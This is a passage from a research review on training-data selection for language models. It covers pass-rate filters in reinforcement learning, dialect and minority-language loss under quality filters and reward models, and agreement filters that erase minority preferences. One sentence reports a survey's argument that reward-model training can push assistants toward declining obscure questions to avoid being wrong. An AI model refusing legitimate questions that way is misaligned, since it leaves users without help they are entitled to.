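where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, which is why pass-rate filters drop such prompts. *DAPO* (2025) describes a version called dynamic sampling, which generates 16 responses per prompt, applies the filter, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this to several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

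If the model solves a prompt with probability p on each independent attempt, the filter discards that prompt after n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

If a model solves a prompt 2% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight tries, and the filter then drops the prompt. The filter also drops more prompts in languages where the model is weaker. If the model solves each English prompt half the time and each Kannada prompt a tenth of the time, the filter keeps 99% of the English prompts and 57% of the Kannada ones.

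Filters used in practice change the mix of training prompts. The filter in the *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which uses four attempts per prompt, removed 74% of the mathematics prompts but only 44% of those about images and text. These figures combine prompts that were too hard with prompts that were too easy. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes a filter that uses only two attempts for programming prompts, so it would drop a prompt with even odds of success half the time. Removing the prompts with pass rates of 0% and 100% still improved the average result. Keeping only prompts with pass rates of at least 50% but below 100% lowered the average to 59.44, compared with 60.24 without a filter.

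Pass rates also work for open-ended requests, if a judge marks the responses against a rubric. In *QUBRIC* (2026), keeping only prompts with pass rates of 20–50% raised the score on difficult chat prompts by 6.8 points compared with no filter. The range affected which skills improved. Moving it to 40–60%, with almost the same amount of data, lowered the score on creative prompts from 39.5 to 37.1 and raised the score on another test, PLawBench, from 41.3 to 42.9.

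### Can a dropped prompt come back?

Dropping a prompt on which every attempt has failed does almost no immediate harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms this with 190 mathematics problems on which all 512 attempts had the same result. Training on them mainly held the model close to its starting point. The lasting harm depends on whether the dropped prompt is tried again later.

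DAPO applies its filter afresh to each batch, so a prompt dropped from one batch can be kept in a later one. The system in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) goes through its active prompts about six times in 1,000 training steps. With eight attempts per pass, a prompt with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would have a 62% chance of surviving the filter at least once in six passes, even if the model never improved.

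A filter that runs only once, before training, permanently excludes the prompts it rejects. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such filters unreliable, because prompts can become informative or uninformative as the model changes. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model repeatedly on the same 1,024 mathematics prompts. Using 64 attempts per prompt, they found that about 120 prompts went from unsolved to solved over a short stretch of training, and 103 to 116 went from solved to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance in sampling, so a prompt that looks impossible may be one the model can sometimes solve.

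Zhu and colleagues also found a way to learn from prompts on which every attempt fails. Failed attempts on prompts that the model later solved tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning. Their method therefore penalises these failures more heavily, since the model seems most able to change course there. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 questions, so the gains were about three questions in 2024 and two in 2025. As a simpler safeguard, *sGPO* (2026) excludes prompts with no success in eight attempts from the main training groups but mixes a fraction of them back into every phase.

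Training systems can also drop prompts because the model has learned them. The system in *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes any prompt with a pass rate above 80%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* also removes solved prompts permanently. It reports that under ordinary GRPO, 81.2% of fully solved prompts were still fully solved an epoch later, while nearly a fifth were not. If a skill has only a handful of prompts, removing them could leave no examples to correct such a lapse.

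A rising average can hide the loss of rare successes during reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares 1,024 answers per question before and after training on mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the trained model never solved two combinatorics questions, one of which the original had solved three times and the other once. On the next year's competition, the trained model solved two questions that the original never had. With counts this small, chance could explain most of these changes on individual questions.

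### How much can selection save?

Later experiments support the case that LIMA and AlpaGasus made for small datasets. Models trained on 10% of the pool, chosen by Zeng and colleagues' quality selector, scored higher on tasks than models trained on a random 25%. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a 15% subset chosen by BIDS averaged 47.1 after four epochs, while those trained on the full dataset averaged 46.9 after one epoch and 46.7 after four. Rare users may also benefit if the assistant is better in general.

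Models with equal average scores can still have different strengths. Compared with four epochs on the full data, training on the BIDS subset gained 5.2 points on BBH and 5.5 on IFEval but lost 4.5 and 5.4 on two mathematics tests. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports a similar trade-off. One model trained on the 10% of examples ranked most difficult scored 35.5 on BBH, against 40.9 with the full data, but its win rate in a comparison of chat responses was higher, at 7.6% against 5.7%.

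### Unusual requests

Theory suggests that uncommon tasks need more examples than common ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, treat fine-tuning as an update of beliefs about what a prompt calls for. Their "prior barrier" is

B = log(support for the strongest wrong interpretation / support for the right one),

where support means how strongly the pretrained model leans towards an interpretation. In their bound, overcoming a positive barrier takes up to 8B/ε additional examples, where ε measures how well an average example separates the two interpretations. If the model initially favours the wrong one by 20 to 1, B is about 3. With ε at 0.1, that comes to about 240 more examples. A selector that gives every task the same number could therefore leave the uncommon ones short.

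The experiments support the theory only weakly. Wang and colleagues chose 5,000 or 10,000 demonstrations from a pool of about 300,000 and tested two models on five abilities. LESS did worse than random choice in all four settings. In one of them, random choice beat six established selection methods and tied with Wang and colleagues' own method, which chooses more demonstrations for tasks with high barriers. That method beat an equal split between the five abilities by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The published scores are averages over the abilities, so they don't show whether the uncommon tasks improved.

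Later training may also make an assistant worse at handling unusual requests. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that reward models learn mostly from common cases. Training an assistant with these models can then push it towards generic answers, or towards declining obscure questions to avoid being wrong.

A developer can protect unusual requests by exempting them from selection. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a recipe in which a model tags each instruction in detail. The recipe keeps every instruction with at least one tag that appears fewer than 200 times, and a random 30% of instructions with tags that appear 200 to 500 times. This protects requests about uncommon subjects, but not requests that combine common subjects in an uncommon way.

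## Do quality scores remove minority languages and dialects?

One filter for pretraining data removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, but only about 8% of all documents. The evidence on alignment data is less direct, because researchers have mostly tested how scorers rate the same text in two dialects and have rarely counted what a selector would remove. These paired tests separate dialect from content better than the pretraining evidence does, but they are weaker evidence about whether filtering removes a group's text.

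### What pretraining filters remove

Many African Americans speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Its rules allow speakers to leave out "is" in sentences such as "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining collections for AAL, using a classifier that earlier researchers had built from tweets. They found very little in any collection, from 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. FineWeb-Edu keeps only web pages with high scores for educational value, whereas RedPajama-v2 applies relatively little filtering.

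These collections draw on different sources, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. But FineWeb-Edu is a stricter subset of FineWeb, where the classifier labelled about 0.03% of documents as AAL. That gives an enrichment ratio of roughly 0.03, so AAL's share fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. Genre probably accounts for part of the fall, because a filter for educational pages also removes chat, forum posts and song lyrics in every other variety of English.

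C4, an older web collection, allows a cleaner comparison because it exists in two versions. The makers of the standard version removed every page containing a word from a block list of offensive terms. This filter is cruder than a quality score, but it also removes whole pages. It kept 365 million of 395 million documents (92%), but only 280,604 of the 447,032 documents labelled as AAL (63%). The enrichment ratio is 0.68, close to the 0.67 for coding examples in AlpaGasus.

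### How much of it was really dialect?

Much of the text that the classifier labelled as AAL wasn't AAL. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to check a sample from C4. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50–60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators also thought that native speakers probably hadn't written 51% of the texts in the filtered version that did have features of AAL.

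The block list probably removed real dialect. A second classifier, which looks for points of grammar, found every feature of AAL less often in the filtered version, and omission of "is", the most common feature before filtering, became much rarer. The list removed 37% of the documents labelled AAL, but the true loss could be well above or below that because many of the labels were wrong. If at most 45% of the 447,032 documents were AAL, about 246,000 or more were not, so in principle all 166,428 that the list removed could have been mislabelled.

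Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. They took equal numbers of documents from RedPajama-v2 in AAL and in standard English, which they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia articles as examples of good writing.

This test is weaker evidence than the number of filters suggests. It used only documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and in C4 the annotators had found features of AAL in less than a third of such documents. Many of the rest may have deserved lower scores. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect some scores. In a second test on more reliable examples of AAL, 11 filters scored transcripts of conversation above tweets and song lyrics, but it included no standard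 English conversations for comparison.

The loss of dialect text from pretraining data still matters for alignment. If a selector later drops dialect examples from the demonstrations, the assistant has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, and these collections contain very little AAL.

### How reward models score dialect

Reward models score responses, usually for reinforcement learning, but teams can also use them to rank training examples. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each paired with a better and a worse response, after removing the programming questions. They used rules to rewrite the prompts and responses in African American Language (AAL), changing "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

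The models scored the better response higher about 78% of the time on the original text and about 74% of the time on the AAL version. All 17 did worse on AAL, 12 of them significantly, and the largest drop was seven points. In the PIN example, one model scored a refusal above an answer containing a PIN when the text was in standard English, but below it when the text was in AAL. For a question about where to euthanise a sick dog, another model scored a helpful answer above a refusal in standard English, but below it in AAL. Mire and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

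Lower accuracy on dialects doesn't necessarily make a selector keep fewer dialect examples, but it does make the selector more likely to keep the wrong ones. This is the problem described earlier, where a scorer makes larger errors on unfamiliar text.

A general penalty for dialect would reduce the number of dialect examples kept, but results conflict on whether one exists. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 models gave lower scores to responses in African American Language (AAL) than to the same responses in standard English, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. These effect sizes come from paired comparisons, so they don't measure how far an AAL example would fall in the ranking of a whole pool. The team then tested the models on 2,365 texts by AAL speakers, most of them tweets, each paired with a human-written standard English version. Nine models significantly favoured AAL, six favoured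 standard English and two showed no clear preference.

The rewriting rules may explain some of this disagreement. Reviewers in earlier work rated the naturalness of the respelling rules at about 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have given lower scores for awkward text as well as for dialect. Mire and colleagues point instead to the human-written texts, which had no prompts and differed greatly from the data reward models usually score. Either way, the evidence for a consistent penalty depends on machine-made AAL.

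All 17 models scored a standard English reply to an AAL prompt above an AAL reply. Many users may want that. Deas et al. and Mire et al. both cite a study in which African American users preferred a chatbot that replied in standard English. An assistant has to understand a dialect to serve its speakers, but it doesn't necessarily have to write in it.

For data selection, this makes it important to test dialect questions with standard English answers, since many real conversations pair the two. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) did so with ten reward models, using reasoning problems that exist in both varieties and changing only the dialect of the question. The average effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. Models scored the standard version higher on algorithm problems and the AAL version higher on logic and planning problems, with no significant difference on mathematics.

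The results differed again when Yang had the models score single words. Words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in standard ones, such as "Calculate". A reward model's scores for isolated words therefore poorly predict how it will score a whole conversation. If the results for whole problems carry over to ordinary requests, selecting by reward score would remove few dialect questions overall, but it could change which subjects the remaining ones cover.

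### What dialect does to influence scores

Influence scores may be a bigger problem, because they depend on gradients and dialect changes gradients a great deal. Yang measured this in nine base models, which were pretrained but not aligned. For each problem, Yang computed the cosine similarity between the gradients from the standard English and AAL versions. If dialect had no effect, the two gradients would be nearly the same. For comparison, Yang also tested pairs of unrelated standard English problems, and standard English text with deliberate typing errors.

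| Compared with a standard English problem | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAL | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

A question and its dialect version thus had less similar gradients than two unrelated questions in standard English. A separate model that compares texts by meaning gave the dialect pairs similarities of 0.92 or more, so the meaning had hardly changed. But switching to AAL changed the gradients about as much as deleting roughly every seventh character. A gradient-based selector could therefore have trouble telling dialect from damaged text.

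Yang did not test data selection, so this is an inference. Suppose a team scores training examples by gradient similarity to a validation set that is entirely in standard English. Based on Yang's figures, standard examples would average about 0.57 and AAL examples about 0.35. If scores in the pool had the same standard deviation as similarities between unrelated standard problems, which was 0.10, the AAL average would be 2.2 standard deviations lower. If the 2,000 rare examples in the earlier hypothetical pool of 100,000 were in AAL and the team kept the top 10% of the pool, it would keep fewer than one of them on average.

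Real losses would probably be smaller. Yang's problems all came from one reasoning benchmark, whereas an alignment pool also contains recipes, code and poetry, whose gradients presumably differ more from one another. Yang's gradients also covered the wording of the question, but supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response, so a dialect question with a standard English answer might have a fairly ordinary gradient. Adding dialect examples to the validation set as their own subtask should also help, if the gradients of different dialect texts are similar.

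The nine models' loss on AAL was about 0.56 per token higher, which makes its perplexity about 1.75 times as high. A filter that treats high perplexity as a sign of poor quality would therefore remove AAL. Selecting for high loss would probably favour it, as it can favour other rare text.

Dialect affects how well models perform. In Yang's tests, accuracy was about 3 points lower on AAL questions than on the standard versions, while typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Yang trained no models, so the experiment can't show how much of the AAL gap comes from data selection.

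### When filtering helps a language

Strict filtering can also improve a model in a language other than English. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested this in *Repetition over Diversity* by pretraining models on German web documents. From about 500 million documents, their strictest filter kept the roughly 5% that were coherent, informative and educational. They trained one model on this subset for 3.6 passes and another on a random sample for one pass, with the same total amount of training.

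The model trained on filtered data averaged 39.2% on six German tests, compared with 34.4% for the model trained on randomly selected data. The advantage was slightly greater with a larger model and remained after fine-tuning on German instructions, when the larger filtered model answered 24.0% of prompts correctly and the larger random one answered 18.0%. Repeating the filtered data about seven times did no harm. For German in general, the improvement in quality outweighed the loss of variety.

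The result depended heavily on the filter. A model trained on another team's filtered German dataset averaged 33.1%, worse than random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that labelled and classified that dataset's documents. They warn that their own filter may work less well in languages that the scoring model handles poorly. They did not test for bias between groups of German speakers, so the gain for German doesn't rule out losses for people who write in a German dialect.

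A quality filter trained only on English data can also work for other languages. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, a 2025 paper on pretraining, such a filter narrowed the performance gap between bilingual and monolingual models to less than 1%.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to many more languages. They translated about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. When they trained 1-billion-parameter models on English and 20 other languages, selecting data with one of these classifiers raised average accuracy from 38.5% to 41.4%. The classifiers did about as well as the best existing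 multilingual filter.

Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best 10% of documents within each language and preserved the original balance between languages, so no language could lose its share. In languages missing from its training data, the classifier still distinguished encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages, but it gave lower scores overall. A single cutoff for the whole pool would therefore remove more documents from those languages than from others of equal quality, unless a sampling rule also set each language's share.

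The best cutoff can also vary by language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found that French and Spanish models did better with the top 15% of documents than with the top 10%. For Arabic, which has less web text, keeping 56% scored about half a point higher than keeping 10% or 20% and repeating it. That difference is small, since changing only the classifier's random seed moved Arabic results by 0.3 points.

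### Do these results cover truly small languages?

The studies that trained models mainly used languages with large amounts of text. German has enough web text that keeping 5% of the documents still leaves 28 billion tokens. In a language with 1 billion tokens, keeping 5% would leave 50 million. Pretraining on even a modest 5 billion tokens would then take 100 passes through the same text, and Aynetdinov and colleagues made no more than about seven. They limit their conclusions to languages with large amounts of data.

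For languages beyond the 100 largest in their data, Sabolčec and colleagues examined only the scores, comparing the classifier's ratings with those of three large language models. The ratings nearly always rose and fell together. One exception was Asháninka, an Indigenous language of Peru, where one of the three models didn't agree with the classifier. Agreement is reassuring only if the models can read the language, and few models can write in these languages at all. If the classifier and the models misread a text in the same way, they will give it similar but wrong ratings.

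Philippy and colleagues' check of Luxembourgish showed that a collection labelled as a small language can consist largely of text in other languages. A strict filter could improve such a collection more than a German one, because there is more to remove, but only if the scorer recognises the small language well enough to keep the real examples.

### Selecting multilingual alignment data

The most informative experiment would apply a single quality cutoff to a multilingual alignment pool, then report how much of each language's data was kept and how well the trained model performs in that language. Nobody seems to have done this for very small languages, but several studies come close.

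Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LangGPS*, applied existing selectors, including LESS, to 97,696 demonstrations from Aya in 31 languages. They tested the resulting models in 22 languages and found that the selectors' benefits were inconsistent. Their remedy is to select first for how clearly a model separates each example from other languages. It uses the silhouette score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

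where a is an example's average distance from others in its own language, measured in the model's internal representations, and b is its average distance from examples in the nearest other language. An example with a = 8 and b = 10 scores 0.2. If the distances are the other way round, it scores −0.2. The method keeps the highest-scoring share within each language and then applies an ordinary selector to what remains.

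This first step improved the results of existing selectors, especially for low-resource languages. That suggests ordinary selectors had been missing something those languages needed, although it doesn't show how many of their examples the selectors had removed. The same step could also remove messages that mix two languages, since these would probably be close to both languages and get low scores. Ye and colleagues themselves found that low-scoring examples can help a model connect one language with another.

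Quality scorers built for English are likely to misjudge text in other languages. *M-DaQ* (2025) describes general-purpose language models as unreliable for judging multilingual data because they score inconsistently across languages. It trains a dedicated multilingual scorer instead.

The best direct test of pruning alignment data in a single language was done in Hindi. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, used a language model to translate about 200,000 English demonstrations and a similar number of preference pairs into Hindi. Another model graded each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy and three other qualities, and the team kept only those that scored 5. A further filter checked that each response still matched its prompt. About half the Hindi data remained after filtering.

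The team did not filter the 200,000 English demonstrations, so Hindi's share of the demonstrations fell from half to about a third. The table compares models trained with all the Hindi data to models trained with the filtered data, for translations by a language model (Llama) and by Google's translation service.

| Hindi test | Llama: all / filtered | Google: all / filtered |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 44.3% / 43.4% | 43.6% / 43.4% |
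| Following precise instructions | 57.1% / 55.5% | 58.8% / 55.7% |
| Difficult conversations (out of 10) | 4.5 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 4.6 |
| Open-ended questions (out of 5) | 4.4 / 4.4 | 4.2 / 4.4 |

Mathematics scores barely changed, and the conversation scores, which come from only 40 prompts, moved in opposite directions. Instruction-following scores fell with both translators, by 1.6 and 3.2 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering saves training time without much loss of accuracy, which is fair for most of these tests. They didn't test a random half of the Hindi data for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter chose better examples than random selection would have.

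The cut did little harm in Hindi because so much data remained. In another of Paul and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned only on English demonstrations got 30.1% of the Hindi mathematics problems right. Adding 20,000 Hindi examples raised this to 38.7%, and 40,000 raised it to 40.8%. Beyond about 60,000, more data made little consistent difference. Halving a set of 200,000 therefore has little effect, but halving a set of 40,000 would lower accuracy on this test by about two points, and losing a set of 20,000 would lower it by more than eight. If Kannada follows a similar curve, Aya's 334 Kannada examples are in the range where losing data lowers accuracy fastest.

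Keeping more languages also has drawbacks when the budget is fixed. Soykan and Şahin (2024), in *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared ways of choosing which languages to include in the demonstrations. No method was best across their three model families and five tests, and performance declined beyond a modest number of languages. Soykan and Şahin also warn against judging such choices by averages over several tests.

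*Centurio* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, found a more favourable trade-off with 100 languages. It varied the share of English in the instruction data and divided the rest equally among the other 99. Languages with little data gained from a larger multilingual share, while more English helped those with a lot of data, but every group did best when English made up between 25% and 75% of the data. With English at 50%, each of the other languages has only about 0.5% of the examples. Giving the smaller languages more than an equal share brought no further benefit.

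## Does filtering preference data remove minority views?

A filter that keeps only the comparisons on which raters agree can cut a view held by 20% of them to less than 1% of the training labels. Many of the comparisons it discards are mistakes, and removing those can produce a better assistant on average. But a four-to-one vote looks the same whether the fifth rater made a mistake or has different values. Most of the evidence comes from preference pairs, and few studies check how well the finished assistant suits people with minority views.

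### How pooling produces a compromise

Teams often use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual way to turn scores into choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the choices in the data. If a share s of the labels favours A, the best-fitting gap is

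r_A − r_B = ln[s / (1 − s)].

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the secular reply. A reward model fitted to their choices then scores that reply higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The other 20% would need the faith-based reply to score higher, but a model that has no information about the user gives each reply only one score. It therefore treats the raters as a single person who picks the secular reply four times out of five.

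The compromise doesn't always favour the larger group, because a smaller group with more consistent preferences can outvote it. If 60% of raters choose A 60% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 95% of the time, A gets only 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 38% of the votes.

### What an agreement filter does to a 20% minority

Now suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each pair. The team keeps a pair only if at least four of them agree, and records only the winning answer. The secular reply wins by that margin with probability

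0.8⁵ + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 = 73.7%,

and the religious reply with probability

0.2⁵ + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 = 0.67%.

The team keeps 74.4% of the pairs, and the religious reply is preferred in about 0.9% of those (0.67/74.4). The table separates the effect of dropping pairs from the effect of recording only the preferred reply.

| Training labels | Minority share | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, every vote | 20% | 1.4 |
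| All pairs, winner only | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Pairs with four or five in agreement, every vote | 11.7% | 2.0 |
| Pairs with four or five in agreement, winner only | 0.9% | 4.7 |

Recording only the winner of each vote removes more of the minority views than dropping the pairs on which annotators were divided. A team that wants to filter can therefore avoid much of the loss by training on all five votes.

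The filter also removes a larger share of the data on contested subjects. It keeps 98% of pairs when 5% of raters dissent, 48% when 35% dissent, and 37.5% when opinion is evenly split. A reward model trained on the filtered data therefore learns mostly from questions on which raters largely agree.

Even without a filter, pooling raters' labels can nearly eliminate the minority answer. In theory, training against a reward model multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β controls how closely the assistant must stay to its starting point. With β at 0.1, a usual setting for direct preference optimisation, a gap of 1.4 multiplies the odds by about a million. Filtering is therefore not the only problem, although real training stops well short of that limit. Filtering matters most when the data could have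 taught the model to tell users apart. If some prompts mention the user's faith, a model can learn to answer those differently, but only if enough of the religious raters' labels remain.

### The case for filtering

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all of HH, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used that model to measure the gap between the two responses in each pair, then trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 compared the final assistants' answers with the answers human raters had preferred. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose from 80.1% with all the data to 89.8% with 60% of it. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 64.3% to 75.0% with half the data. The best random subsets reached only 80.5% for Llama-2-7B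 and 68.8% for Mistral-7B.

Many of the discarded labels seem to have been poor. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgements matched the original label less than half the time in the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% of the time in the 20% with the largest. Reward models trained only on the small-gap pairs were also right less than half the time. Random errors would not usually push accuracy below 50%, so some of these pairs may reflect a consistent preference opposed to the majority's.

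The filter removes pairs with a small absolute gap between the reward model's scores, whether or not the label matches the model's ranking. People tend to be divided on these pairs. If half the pairs split 95–5 and the other half 80–20, keeping the half with the larger gaps would cut minority labels from 12.5% to 5% of the total.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from the true split of opinion, and conclude that the difference between them, the error, is smallest for pairs with large, consistent gaps. But their formula multiplies two averages as if they were independent, when both depend on the gap g. For a single pair, the error is g/(1 + eᵍ). By this calculation, evenly split pairs cause no error, because either label gives the same loss, and the error peaks when about 78% of raters agree.

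Filtering raised the reward models' predicted accuracy but hardly changed their actual accuracy on test pairs. The models had become more confident, as the wider gap in the five-rater example would suggest. Lin and colleagues found that keeping less than about half of the data made the assistants worse, and they suspect that the reward model had learned a "relatively simplified preference". GPT-4's verdicts can't show whether a minority of users liked the answers less.

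### Which labels are mistakes?

HH has only one rater per comparison, so nobody can measure how much raters agree. Cleaning methods use models as a substitute for that measure. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 of these methods. They use a language model, a reward model or a simple rule to identify suspect pairs, then remove the pairs or flip their labels.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the HH dataset with a committee of eight reward models. No model agreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%. These two groups make up 39% of the harmlessness pairs but 21% of the helpfulness pairs, so a filter based on the committee would remove a larger share of the judgements about harm.

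To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three people re-label 160 pairs and explain their choices. Of the labels that the whole committee and most of the annotators rejected, about 64% were plain errors, such as preferring a reply that suggested board games when the user had asked for anything but board games. Where the annotators disagreed with one another, only 2% of cases were errors. In 94%, the question was a matter of taste, or the annotators had different criteria or thresholds for what counts as good enough.

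Their cleaning method is designed to account for this difference. It flips the labels that all eight models disagree with and keeps most of the pairs on which the models disagree with each other. For 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated the resulting assistant at least as good as one trained on the original data, which was the best result among the methods compared.

Even this method could remove minority views. About 18% of the rejected labels that Yeh and colleagues examined involved taste, criteria or thresholds, and flipping those labels reverses someone's real preference. The method also deletes harmlessness pairs when only one to three models agree with the label, which removes 31% of all harmlessness pairs. Yeh and colleagues delete them because both responses are often bad, but unusual views about harm would fall into the same group. The eight reward models can also share a bias, such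 as their uneven scoring of dialect.

### Telling noise from principled disagreement

One round of votes can't distinguish rater error from a minority preference. In one hypothetical pool, every rater prefers the same answer but picks the other by mistake a fifth of the time. In another, a fifth of the raters always prefer the other answer. With five random raters per pair, both pools would produce four-to-one votes equally often. If the team asked the same raters about the same pair again, those in the first pool would repeat their earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while those in the second would always repeat it.

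*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends building such repeats into data collection. It estimates that repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Measuring the split of opinion on every pair would cost far more, because Lin and colleagues calculate that a contested pair would need 28 to 97 ratings.

Raters sometimes contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from many countries, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although this test covered only three pairs of prompts.

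Removing inconsistent raters changes which prompts count as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters by consistency and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix lists 17 prompts that flip when only consistent raters vote and 11 that flip when only inconsistent raters vote. The 18.6% may combine the two groups, since 28 prompts is 18.6% of about 150. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flips only about 11%.

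It's also unclear whether these raters were unreliable. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency without repeating questions. They took the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the same person had rated. By this measure, someone who gives a graphic self-harm request a 95 and a question about prevention a 5 looks less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90, even if the first person would give exactly the same scores next week. The filter may therefore remove people who judge each request on its details, which would also remove a more permissive view of harm.

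Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't disproportionately affect one demographic group. But that analysis included only 97 raters and could have missed smaller effects.

Repeating a question doesn't always reveal why raters disagree. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting, and their disagreement may reflect the instructions more than their values. The format of the question also matters. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people judge 720 HH pairs in two ways, by scoring each response separately and by choosing between them. When people chose between responses, dropping the most disputed 13% of pairs raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1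 is perfect. But the pairs disputed in one format overlapped only about 25% with those disputed in the other. An agreement filter would therefore discard many pairs that the same people would have agreed on in the other format.

### Keeping the pairs on which a minority disagrees

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, do the opposite of an agreement filter. They train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, using PRISM ratings. They start from a general reward model and keep only the pairs on which a country's raters preferred the response that this model scored lower. Each pair then gets a weight of

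exp[(r_preferred − r_rejected) / β],

using the general model's scores and capped at 1. With β at 1, a disagreement of half a point gets a weight of 0.61 and one of three points gets 0.05.

The table shows how often the country models predicted their own raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The first two columns of results use a general model from OpenAssistant, and the last uses a larger one from Tülu 3.

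| Training pairs | OpenAssistant: all test pairs | OpenAssistant: test pairs where raters and general model disagree | Tülu 3: all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Disagreements, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Disagreements, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Disagreements, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

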